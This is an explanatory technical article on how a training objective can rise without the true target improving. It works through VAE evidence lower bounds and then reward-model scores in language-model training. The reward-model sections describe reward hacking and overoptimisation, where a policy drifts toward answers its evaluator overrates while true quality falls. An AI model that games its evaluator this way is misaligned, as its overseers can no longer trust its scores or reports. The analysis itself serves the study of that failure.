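# Closing the gap in a training objective without improving the true target: from variational autoencoders to reward models

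## What the gap in an objective is, and two ways to close it

A training objective is the number that a learning algorithm tries to raise or lower as it adjusts a model's parameters. Ideally it would be the quantity that the model's builders care about, such as how probable a statistical model makes the observed data, or how good a chatbot's answers are. That quantity is often impossible to compute, or impractical to compute millions of times, so builders train on a stand-in. The quantity they care about is the true target, and the difference between the target and the stand-in is the gap, or slack. When the stand-in improves, the target may have improved too, or the gap may have changed while the target stayed the same or got worse.

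Variational autoencoders (VAEs), a family of generative models introduced in 2014, make this easy to see because their gap has an exact formula. Training language models against learned scores is a looser parallel. The parallel is a hypothesis, and the algebra below gives one reason to be cautious about it.

### Latent variables, encoders and the ELBO

A latent-variable model explains each observation x by an unobserved quantity z. For an image of a handwritten digit, z might be a short list of numbers that describe the digit's slant, thickness and shape. The model consists of a prior p(z), which gives the probability of each z before an image is seen, and a decoder p(x|z), a neural network that turns z into a distribution over images. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes a simple version in which z comes from a standard Gaussian and the decoder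 outputs the probability that each pixel is on.

The decoder should make the real data probable, so the true target is the log-likelihood, log p(x). Computing it requires integrating over every z that could have produced x, and this integral has no closed form and no efficient estimator. The true posterior p(z|x), the distribution over latent values given the image, is intractable for the same reason, since p(z|x) = p(x,z) / p(x). A VAE therefore adds a second network, the encoder q(z|x), which takes in x and outputs an approximate posterior from a limited family, usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates.

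The formula for the gap takes three steps. Bayes' rule gives log p(x) = log p(x,z) − log p(z|x) for every z. Averaging both sides over values of z drawn from the encoder leaves the left side alone, because log p(x) does not depend on z. Adding and subtracting log q(z|x) on the right then gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]

where E_q stands for the average over the encoder's distribution. The first average contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate, and it is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximate to the true posterior, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. Rearranged:

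ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

So the KL divergence is both the error of the encoder and the gap in the objective.

### Moving the approximation, or moving the model

Kingma and Welling conclude from this identity that maximising the ELBO approximately maximises the likelihood, which improves the generative model, and also minimises the divergence, which improves the encoder. This is usually what happens, but the identity guarantees only that the log-likelihood minus the divergence rises, and it matters whether the rise came from changing the encoder or the generative model.

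The encoder's parameters appear only in the KL term, so improving the encoder while the decoder stays fixed raises the ELBO by tightening the bound, without changing the likelihood. The decoder's parameters appear in both terms, since the decoder and the prior together determine the true posterior. A change to the decoder can therefore raise the ELBO either by making the data more probable or by reshaping the true posterior into one that the encoder's limited family already fits.

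Suppose a model has a log-likelihood of −90 and a gap of 3, so its ELBO is −93. A better encoder might cut the gap to 1, which raises the ELBO to −91. If the decoder instead changes so that its posteriors are almost perfectly Gaussian, the gap might fall to 0.5 and the log-likelihood to −90.5, which also gives an ELBO of −91. The ELBO alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes, and someone who also watches the gap would prefer the second, even though its lower log-likelihood makes it the worse model.

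The decoder's route occurs in practice. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) compared decoders trained alongside simple Gaussian encoders with decoders trained alongside more flexible ones, and found that the decoders trained with simple encoders had true posteriors closer to the simple Gaussian form. Whether this adaptation lowers the likelihood has to be measured, because a decoder may have many equally good ways to model the data and may settle on one that is easy to invert.

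### Policies, reward models and signed error

In the language-model cases, training adjusts a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each answer y to a prompt x. A score from an evaluator stands in for quality. The classic evaluator is a reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual recipe. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, ask people to choose between pairs of its outputs, train a second network (the reward model) to give the preferred answers higher scores, and then adjust the policy to raise its expected score. Another language model acting as judge, a vote among samples, or a person can replace the reward model.

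The evaluator's counterpart to the ELBO identity is

score = true quality + signed error

with the error positive when the evaluator overrates an answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the same convention, while Liu and colleagues put the error on the other side of the equation, which flips its sign.

The formula requires score and quality to be on a common scale, which reward models do not provide. In the standard preference model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Signed error is easiest to interpret when quality is the probability that an answer is correct and the score estimates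 that probability.

Even then, quality can depend on the policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies evaluators that score a half-finished solution by its chance of ending in success, which depends on the policy that completes it. The paper splits the error into the evaluator's error in estimating the success rate under one policy and the difference between that rate and the rate under another policy. If a stronger policy takes over, an evaluator that used to overrate half-finished solutions can become accurate without changing. In that case quality has risen, because the solutions are now more likely to succeed.

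A VAE's ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, so an ELBO of −91 guarantees a log-likelihood of at least −91. An evaluator's score gives no such bound on quality, because its error can have either sign, and errors of opposite sign can cancel, so an average can conceal them. Maximising the ELBO tends to shrink its gap, because the ELBO is the target minus the gap. A score is quality plus an error, so maximising it pushes the error upward, favouring answers that the evaluator overrates. This causes overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. A decoder drifts toward posteriors that its encoder can fit, but a policy usually needs something besides the raw score to move it toward answers that its evaluator judges accurately.

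### The KL-penalised objective

One candidate for that pull is a term that most such training already includes. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard objective as

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. They give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

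π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the starting policy by exp(score/β). If one answer scores 0.1 above another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, about 2.7, when β is 0.1, and by about 148 when β is 0.02. If the score is quality plus error, the weight is exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β), so overrating an answer by 0.1 increases its weight by the same factor as a real improvement of 0.1 in quality.

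Substituting the optimum back into the objective gives, for each prompt, β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). Like the ELBO, this is a fixed quantity minus a divergence. But while the reward model stays fixed, Z(x) cannot change, and the divergence can shrink only if the policy moves closer to π_opt. When the divergence reaches zero, the policy has fully optimised the penalised score, but this does not show how much of that score was error.

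### Signed error, calibration error and uncertainty

People use "evaluator error" loosely for three quantities that can change independently. Signed error, described above, is measured on a single answer, while calibration error compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies over a collection of answers. The usual way to measure calibration error is to sort answers into bins by stated probability, take the absolute difference in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, and average those differences weighted by bin size. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines this measure along with several others.

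A judge can score perfectly on this measure and still be no help in choosing between answers. Suppose 70 percent of a batch of answers are correct and the judge gives every answer a 70 percent chance of being correct. Its calibration error and average signed error are both zero, but it underrates each correct answer by 0.3 and overrates each wrong one by 0.7, for an average absolute error of 0.42.

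Uncertainty is the evaluator's estimate of how wrong it may be. *RewardUQ* (2026) is a framework for comparing reward models that report uncertainty. It covers the common method of training several scoring networks and using their mean as the score and their spread as the uncertainty. A preference counts as confident when the ranges around the two answers' scores do not overlap, and the framework counts confident but false preferences separately. Such cases are to be expected because the spread measures only disagreement among the networks and does not reflect a mistake they all share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses uncertainty to restrain a learning agent, has to assume explicitly that uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error.

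How well a judge's confidence tracks its accuracy depends on the judge and on how one measures its confidence. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, had language models check claims against source documents and took the probability of the verdict word as the judge's confidence. On their public benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence exceeded 0.999 on at least 99 percent of verdicts, right or wrong. For three Qwen3.5 models, the probability that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 0.32 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. At 0.49 confidence is uninformative, and at 0.32 higher confidence is a sign of error. On the company's own data, the same signal from GPT-4.1-mini did well on some checks, reaching 0.995 for grammar.

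*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges such as GPT-4o, when asked to state their confidence in words, clustered at 90 to 100 percent, with accuracy well below that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on answering multiple-choice questions, and found that five had a higher average squared error in their stated probabilities than if they had guessed at random and stated 25 percent confidence. Newer models seem to do better. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that stated confidence has become the more useful signal on recent proprietary judges. Warning Claude Sonnet 4.5 against overconfidence and instructing it to argue both sides cut its calibration error from 8.9 to 3.8 percent on a set of factual checks. So confidence can carry information about accuracy, but how much has to be measured each time.

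### A shift from 50/50 to 90/10

A judge's average error can fall even when neither the judge nor the answers it scores improve. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of answer of equal true quality, and the judge's average absolute error is 0.02 on the first kind, which is easy to assess, and 0.30 on the second. At a 50/50 mix, the average error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16. If the policy moves to 90/10 in favour of the easy kind, the on-policy error (the average over the answers the policy now gives) falls by 70 percent, to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. The error on the original mix is still 0.16.

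Whether training moves the policy that way depends on the signs of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge underrates every answer, by 0.02 for the easy kind and 0.30 for the hard kind. The easy kind then scores 0.28 higher, and with β at about 0.127 the KL-penalised optimum is the 90/10 mix. The average score rises by 0.112. If the judge instead overrates answers by the same amounts, the same training produces a 10/90 mix. The average error grows to 0.272, and the average score again rises by 0.112. If each kind contains equal numbers of overrated and underrated answers, training still favours the overrated ones, most of which by weight are of the hard kind, and about 84 percent of the policy's answers end up being of that kind.

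The score curve is therefore no guide, and each case needs three separate measurements: whether the evaluator became more confident, whether its error fell on a fixed set of answers or only on the policy's current ones, and whether true quality rose by a measure that does not depend on the evaluator. In a VAE, the encoder corresponds to the evaluator. Its confidence is the narrowness of q(z|x), its error is the KL divergence from q(z|x) to the true posterior, and quality is the log-likelihood. These measurements can disagree too. The clearest case is posterior collapse, where the latent variables carry no information about the data and the gap can vanish even though q(z|x) is as wide as the prior.

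## A one-parameter model whose estimate moves to where the bound is tight

The ELBO can rise while the likelihood falls even in a model with one parameter. In their 2011 book chapter, *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, Turner and Sahani analysed this effect in models small enough to solve with algebra. Turner, Berkes and Sahani wrote an earlier version under the same title in 2008.

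Expectation maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit latent-variable models, alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the parameters fixed and computes the true posterior over the latent variables. The M-step holds that posterior fixed and picks the parameters that make the data and latent variables jointly most probable on average. No round of EM can lower the likelihood. When the true posterior is intractable, variational EM replaces it in the E-step with the closest member of a limited family. A round then can't lower the ELBO, but it can lower the likelihood. A VAE also maximises the ELBO, but it updates the encoder and decoder together by gradient steps.

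### One hidden number and one unknown noise level

The chapter introduces the problem with a small example, and a version of it with many observations runs as follows. Behind each observation x is a hidden number z from a standard Gaussian, and x is z plus Gaussian noise of variance a. The noise variance a is the only unknown. The model gives x a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + a. Suppose the average of x² in the data is 2. The log-likelihood per observation is then

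L(a) = −½ log 2π − ½ log(1 + a) − 1/(1 + a)

and its slope is zero where 1 + a = 2, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is a = 1.

The true posterior for z is a Gaussian with mean x/(1 + a) and variance a/(1 + a). Let the approximate posterior have the right mean at every a, but a variance that always stays at 0.3. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same mean depends only on the ratio r of their variances:

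gap = ½(r − 1 − log r), with r = 0.3(1 + a)/a

At a = 1 the true variance is 0.5, so r is 0.6 and the gap is 0.0554 nats. The gap shrinks as a falls from 1, reaching zero at a = 3/7 (about 0.429), where the true variance is also 0.3. Because the likelihood is flat at its peak, a small step down from a = 1 barely lowers the likelihood but still tightens the bound. The ELBO must therefore peak below a = 1.

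Setting the slope of the ELBO to zero gives

a = 0.3 + 2(a/(1 + a))²

The right-hand side is also the M-step update. It estimates the noise as the average squared distance between x and z, which equals the variance of the approximate posterior (0.3) plus the average squared distance from x to the posterior mean. Multiplied out, the equation is a³ − 0.3a² + 0.4a − 0.3 = 0, and its only real solution is about 0.554. If variational EM starts at the correct answer, a = 1, the estimate moves to 0.8, then 0.695, then 0.636, and converges toward 0.554. With the exact posterior variance of 0.5, the M-step at a = 1 returns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the estimate doesn't change.

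| Per observation | a = 1 | a ≈ 0.554 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (nats) | −1.7655 | −1.7828 | −0.0173 |
| Gap (nats) | 0.0554 | 0.0071 | −0.0483 |
| ELBO (nats) | −1.8209 | −1.7899 | +0.0310 |
| Variance of true posterior | 0.500 | 0.357 | −0.143 |
| Variance of approximate posterior | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

The gap shrinks by 87 percent because the true posterior narrows toward the width of the approximate posterior, whose own width doesn't change. The model also becomes a worse description of the data.

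Suppose the data came from a process with a = 1. The correct posterior mean is then 0.5x, but the approximation's mean is now 0.643x, and the KL divergence from the approximation to that process's posterior has risen from 0.055 to 0.096 nats. Inference about the real hidden numbers has therefore got worse. The gap has still shrunk a lot, because it measures only how far the approximation is from the current model's posterior.

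The M-step counts the posterior's spread as part of the noise, so the noise estimate is too low when the posterior is too narrow and too high when it is too wide. With the posterior variance fixed at 0.7, the estimate would settle at about 1.37.

### Why a constant gap does no harm

If the gap were the same number c at every parameter value, the ELBO would be the log-likelihood minus c, so its curve would be lower but peak in the same place. Suppose the variance of the approximate posterior were one hundredth of the true posterior's variance at every value of a, and that training took this dependence on a into account. The ratio r would then be 0.01 and the gap 1.81 nats everywhere. That is more than 30 times the gap at a = 1 in the example above, but the ELBO would still peak at exactly a = 1.

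So the bias comes from the way the gap changes with the parameters. Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon (2026), in *Indirect Variational Inference*, give an approximate formula for it. With one parameter, it reads

shift in the estimate ≈ slope of the gap / curvature of the ELBO

with both measured at the true value. The curvature is the second derivative, which is negative near a peak, so a gap that grows with the parameter pushes the estimate down. A flatter ELBO makes the shift larger. The formula holds only for small shifts. In the example the slope is 0.1 and the curvature −0.05, which predicts a shift of −2 and hence a negative noise variance. The real shift is −0.446. The formula gets the direction right and the size badly wrong.

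Westling and McCormick (2015) reach the same conclusion from general statistical theory in *Beyond prediction*. Under regularity conditions, the variational estimate converges, as data accumulate, to the parameter value that maximises the expected ELBO, computed with the best available approximation at each value. The estimate is correct in the limit if that value is the true one. A tight bound is one way to ensure this, but they point out that variational estimates perform well in many settings where the bound is loose.

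### Two chains over two time steps

Turner and colleagues tested the idea on a model in which different approximations ignore different things. It has two hidden chains, each with two time steps. A chain's second value is λ times its first, plus noise of variance σx², so the dynamical parameter λ controls how persistent the chains are. The observation at each step is the sum of the two chains' values plus noise of variance σy². Everything is Gaussian, so the exact likelihood is available for comparison. With more than 10,000 sampled series, the maximum-likelihood estimates are practically equal to the true values.

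The true posterior contains two kinds of correlation. Each chain's values at the two time steps are correlated because the chain persists. The two chains are correlated because only their sum is visible, so if one value is higher than expected, the other must be lower. The chain-factored approximation keeps the correlation over time but treats the chains as independent. The time-factored approximation keeps the correlation between chains but treats the time steps as independent. The mean-field approximation drops both correlations, so its bound is never tighter than the other two.

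Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, derive the gap for each case. It is half the logarithm of the ratio between the determinant of the true posterior's covariance matrix and that of the approximation's. The table applies their formulas at one of their own settings, λ = 0.9, σx² = 0.19 and σy² = 0.43, with one parameter free at a time and the other two at their true values. (One term in the printed formulas has λ where the algebra requires λ².)

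| Approximation | Gap at the true values (nats per series) | Estimate of λ (true 0.9) | Estimate of σy² (true 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-factored | 0.565 | 0.816 | 1.15 |
| Time-factored | 0.960 | 0.735 | 0.274 |
| Mean-field | 1.059 | 0.735 | 0.434 |

All three approximations underestimate λ because their gaps grow with it. Greater persistence means more correlation over time, which the time-factored and mean-field approximations cannot represent. The chain-factored approximation can represent correlation within each chain, so its gap grows more slowly, but it cannot represent the correlation that persistence also creates between one chain's first value and the other chain's second value.

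The mean-field and time-factored estimates of λ are identical, although the mean-field bound is looser. Their gaps differ by

log[(σx² + σy²)² / (σy²(σy² + 2σx²))]

which does not contain λ. At this setting it is 0.099 nats for every value of λ, so the additional slack has no effect on the estimate.

The loosest bound, from the mean-field approximation, gives by far the best estimate of the noise variance σy². With less observation noise, the sum of the chains is known more exactly and the chains become more correlated. The chain-factored gap therefore shrinks as σy² rises, and its estimate is more than two and a half times the true value. The time-factored gap grows as σy² rises, and its estimate is too low. The mean-field gap combines both effects, which almost cancel near σy² = 0.43. Its slope there is only about −0.012, and the local formula, which failed in the first example, correctly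 predicts a shift of 0.004.

This isn't a reason to prefer mean-field approximations in general. When Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison over a grid of true values, mean-field underestimated the noise where λ and σy² were both small and overestimated it where both were large. It was the best choice in a fairly large region between. When they estimated λ and σy² together, mean-field lost its advantage over the other two approximations, and the biases were often very large. In that case, the tightness of the bound was some guide to which approximation was best, but not an accurate one.

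### Most confident where it is least accurate

The other problem the chapter describes is overconfidence. For a single chain over two steps, before any observation, the best mean-field approximation gives each value a variance equal to 1 − λ² times its true variance. That is 19 percent of the true variance at λ = 0.9 and 2 percent at λ = 0.99, while the KL divergence, −½ log(1 − λ²), grows from 0.83 to 1.96 nats. The approximation treats each hidden value as if its neighbour were known exactly, so it becomes more overconfident as the values depend more on each other. The posterior is narrowest where the approximation is worst, so a narrow posterior is not a sign of accuracy here.

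Turner and colleagues also tried using a single best guess for the hidden values, with no spread. This gives the same estimates of λ as the mean-field approximation, but it fails completely when it has to learn the observation noise. The fitted hidden values match the data perfectly, and the estimated noise variance goes to zero. Although the mean-field approximation is overconfident, even a small posterior spread keeps its noise estimate above zero.

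### Larger models and ways to correct the bias

Balke and colleagues found the same underestimate of persistence in a more realistic simulation, which covered six years of earnings for 30,000 people and included a persistent component and temporary shocks. The true persistence was 0.90, and the mean-field estimate was 0.76. The standard deviation of the temporary shocks was estimated at 0.13, when the true value was 0.23. A Gaussian approximation that allowed correlation over time estimated persistence at 0.89. Nearly all of the bias came from the restriction to independent time steps, and almost none came from imperfect training of the neural network encoder. In this model, the gap caused by that restriction depends only on the parameters and grows with persistence.

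Balke and colleagues then removed the bias without improving the approximation. Their method simulates data from a candidate set of parameters, applies the same biased estimator to the simulated data, and adjusts the candidate until the estimator gives the same estimate as it did on the real data. After ten rounds, persistence was back at 0.90 and the shocks at 0.23. The method requires different true parameters to produce different biased estimates. Turner and colleagues had found that when they estimated two parameters together, several true settings could lead to the same estimate, and concluded that the estimate alone was not enough to correct the bias. The two findings can both be true because whether the estimates can be inverted depends on the model and the approximation.

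Another remedy is to stop using the ELBO to fit the model's parameters. In *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, Rohleff and Schropp (2026) do this for models of how drugs act in different patients. Their algorithm trains the encoder on the ELBO but updates the model using samples reweighted toward the true posterior. They prove that, under their conditions, it converges to stationary points of the likelihood regardless of how well the encoder has trained. A tighter bound can also help. In *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, Titsias (2025) uses one and reports less bias in learned parameters on several datasets.

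More data reduces the bias in some models but not in others. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, studied linear regression with uncertain weights, mostly with 20 data points. A diagonal covariance matrix made the model overestimate the noise and underfit, while a low-rank one, which leaves out uncertainty in most directions, made it underestimate the noise and overfit. They expect both biases to shrink with more data, and their experiments support this. In regression, all the data share one set of weights, whose posterior narrows as data accumulate. In Turner and Sahani's models, each new series has its own hidden values and its own gap, so the bias remains even after 10,000 series. VAEs are similar, with a separate latent variable for each image.

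The small models don't show how much likelihood a neural decoder gives up. In the one-parameter example, closing the gap must lower the likelihood because any move away from a = 1 does, but a neural decoder may have other settings that fit equally well. Turner and colleagues expect the biases to grow with longer series and more chains, because the approximation then ignores more correlation, but they did not test this. Linear Gaussian models also lack the skewed or many-peaked posteriors that a neural decoder can produce. Balke and colleagues went a little further by simulating nonlinear models, where mean-field again did poorly. More flexible Gaussian approximations recovered the persistent part of earnings well but were still biased for other parameters, such as the shape of the temporary shocks.

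## Image autoencoders whose decoder adapts to its encoder

A neural decoder is too complicated to solve by algebra, so only experiments can show how far it adapts to its encoder and what it loses by adapting. Cremer and colleagues took up this question from Turner and Sahani and ran experiments on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 3-bit CIFAR (CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to one bit for each of a pixel's three colours).

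### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

An encoder can miss the true posterior for two reasons. Its family may contain nothing that fits, for example when the posterior has two peaks and every member of the family has one. Or the family may contain a good fit that the network fails to output, because one set of weights has to serve every image. If q* is the family's best fit for a particular image, the two errors are

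approximation gap = log p(x) − ELBO(q*)

amortization gap = ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)

and they add up to the whole gap, log p(x) − ELBO(q).

Cremer and colleagues estimated the log-likelihood by computing two lower bounds and keeping the higher. One bound draws 5,000 samples from the encoder, weights each by p(x,z)/q(z|x), and takes the logarithm of the average weight. The other uses annealed importance sampling, which doesn't depend on the encoder. It starts 100 chains at the prior and moves them through 10,000 intermediate distributions toward the true posterior. To check the second bound, they simulated data from the model, which gives exact posterior samples, and ran the chains backwards from those samples to get an upper bound. The upper and lower bounds were within 0.1 nat of each other for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and within 1 nat for 3-bit CIFAR.

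To find q* for each image, they started from the prior and adjusted the approximation by gradient steps until its ELBO stopped improving, without using the encoder network. This is slow, so they used 1,000 training images from each of the two simpler datasets and 100 from 3-bit CIFAR. The measured approximation gap is too large if the search stops too early, and too small if the log-likelihood estimate is too low.

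### Posteriors in the shape of the encoder's family

On each dataset, Cremer and colleagues trained one model with a factorised Gaussian encoder, whose latent coordinates are independent, and another with a flexible encoder. The flexible encoder passes Gaussian samples through invertible neural transformations, so its distributions can be curved and its coordinates can depend on each other. They then found the distributions in each encoder's family that best fit the posteriors of both models. The last two columns of the table show how far these best fits are from the posteriors, in nats per image.

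| Data | Encoder in training | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Best Gaussian misses by | Best flexible fit misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | −89.80 | −92.57 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | Flexible | −88.94 | −91.79 | 24.60 | 1.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | −97.47 | −104.75 | 3.06 | 1.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | −97.41 | −103.76 | 35.05 | 1.69 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Gaussian | −816.90 | −869.12 | 14.75 | 3.29 |
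| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | −820.56 | −864.28 | 41.06 | 1.60 |

On MNIST, a Gaussian fits the posteriors of the model trained with a Gaussian to within 1.43 nats, but misses those of the model trained with a more flexible distribution by 24.60 nats. The two decoders have the same architecture and model the same digits about equally well, so the difference comes from what each learned alongside its encoder. Cremer and colleagues found the same pattern with larger encoders, where the Gaussian missed by 1.46 and 19.72 nats respectively on MNIST, and by 3.65 and 33.52 nats on Fashion-MNIST.

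This adaptation also helps explain why amortization was often the larger part of the gap. The decoder had already removed much of the error that the limited family would otherwise have caused. In the Gaussian-trained models, amortization accounted for 1.34 nats on MNIST, 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST and 37.47 on 3-bit CIFAR.

The large contrast depends on the training schedule, though. The ELBO rewards the encoder for spreading out its distribution, and in these runs that reward rose from zero to full strength over the early part of training. Without this schedule, the Gaussian's gap on the flexibly trained models was only 2.73 nats on MNIST and 2.92 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.02 and 1.29 on the Gaussian-trained ones. A flexible encoder therefore allows complicated posteriors but doesn't guarantee them. The experiment also had no decoder trained on the exact likelihood as a neutral baseline,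 so it can't show how much of the contrast comes from the Gaussian encoder simplifying the posteriors and how much from the flexible encoder making them more complicated.

With a Gaussian encoder on MNIST, the approximation gap also fell as the decoder grew, from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. A larger decoder can represent more models that are easy to invert. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap was about the same on held-out images as on training images, so the simpler posteriors did not come from memorising the training set.

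### What happened to the likelihood

If adapting to a Gaussian encoder harmed the decoder, the models trained with a flexible encoder should have had clearly higher likelihoods. On MNIST, the flexible model's log-likelihood was higher by 0.86 nats, which makes a typical image about 2.4 times as probable. On Fashion-MNIST it was higher by 0.06 nats, which is less than the uncertainty of the estimate. On 3-bit CIFAR, the Gaussian-trained model's was higher by 3.66 nats. In the runs with larger encoders and the runs without the schedule, the flexible model's log-likelihood was higher on MNIST, by 0.62 and 0.30 nats respectively, and lower on Fashion-MNIST, by 0.19 and 0.32. None of these figures comes with a measure of variation between training runs. The study therefore shows that decoders adapt, but not that adaptation consistently lowers likelihood.

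The 3-bit CIFAR models show that the ELBO can rank two trained models in the wrong order. The flexible model's log-likelihood is 3.66 nats lower, but its gap is 8.50 nats smaller, so its ELBO is 4.84 nats higher.

In the decoder-size experiment, the gap shrank as the likelihood rose. The log-likelihood rose from −100.52 with no hidden layers in the decoder to −84.78 at the intermediate size and −82.19 with four layers. Over the full range, the ELBO with the best Gaussian for each image rose by 20.60 nats, of which 18.33 came from the likelihood and 2.27 from the smaller gap. These are training-set figures, and Cremer and colleagues found on Fashion-MNIST that a larger decoder overfits more, so part of the gain may not carry over to new images.

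A smaller gap can also accompany a worse model because training got stuck at a poor solution, rather than because of a flaw in the ELBO. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian-trained model had an approximation gap of 1.29 nats without the schedule and 3.06 nats with it. But the model trained without the schedule had a log-likelihood 5.09 nats lower and an ELBO 2.15 nats lower, so it was the worse model by both measures.

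In a contrasting experiment, Cremer and colleagues changed only the encoder. They trained a model on MNIST, froze its decoder and replaced its encoder with very small ones that had no hidden layers. The ELBO was −129.83 with a Gaussian variational family and −97.99 with the most flexible family. The log-likelihood stayed at −84.70 because the decoder didn't change. Most of the 32-nat improvement came from reducing the amortization gap, because the transformations that make a family flexible also add capacity to the encoder network.

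### Rotations that leave the likelihood unchanged

A linear decoder can adapt to its encoder without making the model fit the data any worse. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies a decoder that multiplies the latent vector z by a matrix W, then adds a constant and Gaussian noise of variance σ². Under this model, the data have covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. If R is a rotation, replacing W by WR leaves this covariance unchanged, because WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so the model assigns every image the same probability as before.

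The posterior does change. Its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) is WᵀW/σ² + I, which is diagonal only when the columns of W are at right angles. A factorised Gaussian can match the posterior exactly in that case and no other. For a Gaussian posterior with precision matrix P, the best factorised Gaussian leaves a gap of

½ log(product of the diagonal entries of P / determinant of P)

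With two latent variables, noise variance 1, and perpendicular columns with squared lengths 8 and 1, the precisions are 9 and 2, and the gap is zero. A 45-degree rotation makes both diagonal entries of the precision matrix 5.5 but leaves its determinant at 18, so the gap is ½ log(30.25/18), or 0.26 nats. At 22.5 degrees it is 0.15. The likelihood is the same at every angle, so the ELBO is highest when the columns are perpendicular. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports the same result from rotating a fitted model numerically, with the log-likelihood constant and the bound equal to it only when the columns are perpendicular.

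Lucas and colleagues prove that in this model the ELBO and the likelihood have the same global maximum, and that the ELBO adds no local maxima. Whenever the columns are not perpendicular, a small rotation tightens the bound without affecting the likelihood, so training never has to give up likelihood to close the gap. The likelihood does not determine the rotation, but the ELBO does. At its maximum, the columns of W are the data's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, provided no two of them have equal variance. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) confirms the role of the restriction by showing that linear VAEs with full-covariance encoders fit the data just as well, but have latent axes that point in arbitrary directions.

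Nonlinear decoders can also compensate for a rotation of the latent space. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) points out that rotating the latent space and undoing the rotation inside the decoder leaves the likelihood unchanged if the prior is rotationally symmetric, as a standard Gaussian is. But a nonlinear decoder may need a different rotation at each point, which a single rotation can't provide.

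### When the gap helps to recover real factors

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, worked out what the ELBO prefers when the decoder is curved and adds very little noise. Their result uses the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix whose columns show how the output moves when one latent variable changes slightly. As the noise shrinks, the ELBO with the best factorised encoder approaches

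log p(x) − [Σ log(length of column k of J) − log |det J|]

The bracketed term is the gap, and it is zero exactly when the columns of J are perpendicular. This expression follows from the formula for the rotated linear model, because when the noise is small the posterior's precision matrix is close to JᵀJ divided by the noise variance, and the noise variance cancels. With two latent variables, the gap depends only on the angle between the columns, and is 0.14 nats at 60 degrees and 0.69 nats at 30 degrees.

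As the noise shrinks, the encoder's variance shrinks in proportion, but its error settles at a positive value if the columns are not perpendicular. Earlier work had argued that the ELBO becomes the exact likelihood as the noise approaches zero. Reizinger and colleagues tested this by fixing the decoder at the true mapping and training only the encoder. As they reduced the noise, the ELBO approached the penalised likelihood rather than the plain one.

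They argue that this gap is welcome because likelihood alone can't identify the factors behind the data. If the decoder is flexible enough, many models fit equally well, and in most of them each latent variable mixes several real factors. If the real factors affect the image in perpendicular directions, a penalty on overlapping effects favours the model that keeps the factors separate. The penalty rules out some well-known families of mixed solutions, though nobody had proved that it rules out all of them.

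Their experiments support this when the assumption holds. On synthetic data with three factors and perpendicular effects, models with less decoder noise had lower penalties and recovered the factors better. Recovery got worse when the researchers made the effects overlap. On images of simple coloured shapes, the best model's latent variables had correlations of 0.996 and 0.989 with horizontal and vertical position, 0.989 with colour and 0.933 with size. The researchers left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause difficulties, and suggest that choosing data that fit the assumption probably contributed to their success. The theory also assumes as many latent variables as pixels and an encoder network that can represent any function, although the image experiment worked with far fewer latents.

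This benefit is separate from the likelihood, since a model can become more useful for finding factors while fitting the data no better, or even slightly worse. If all the models that fit the data best have overlapping effects, the penalty pulls the decoder away from the best fit.

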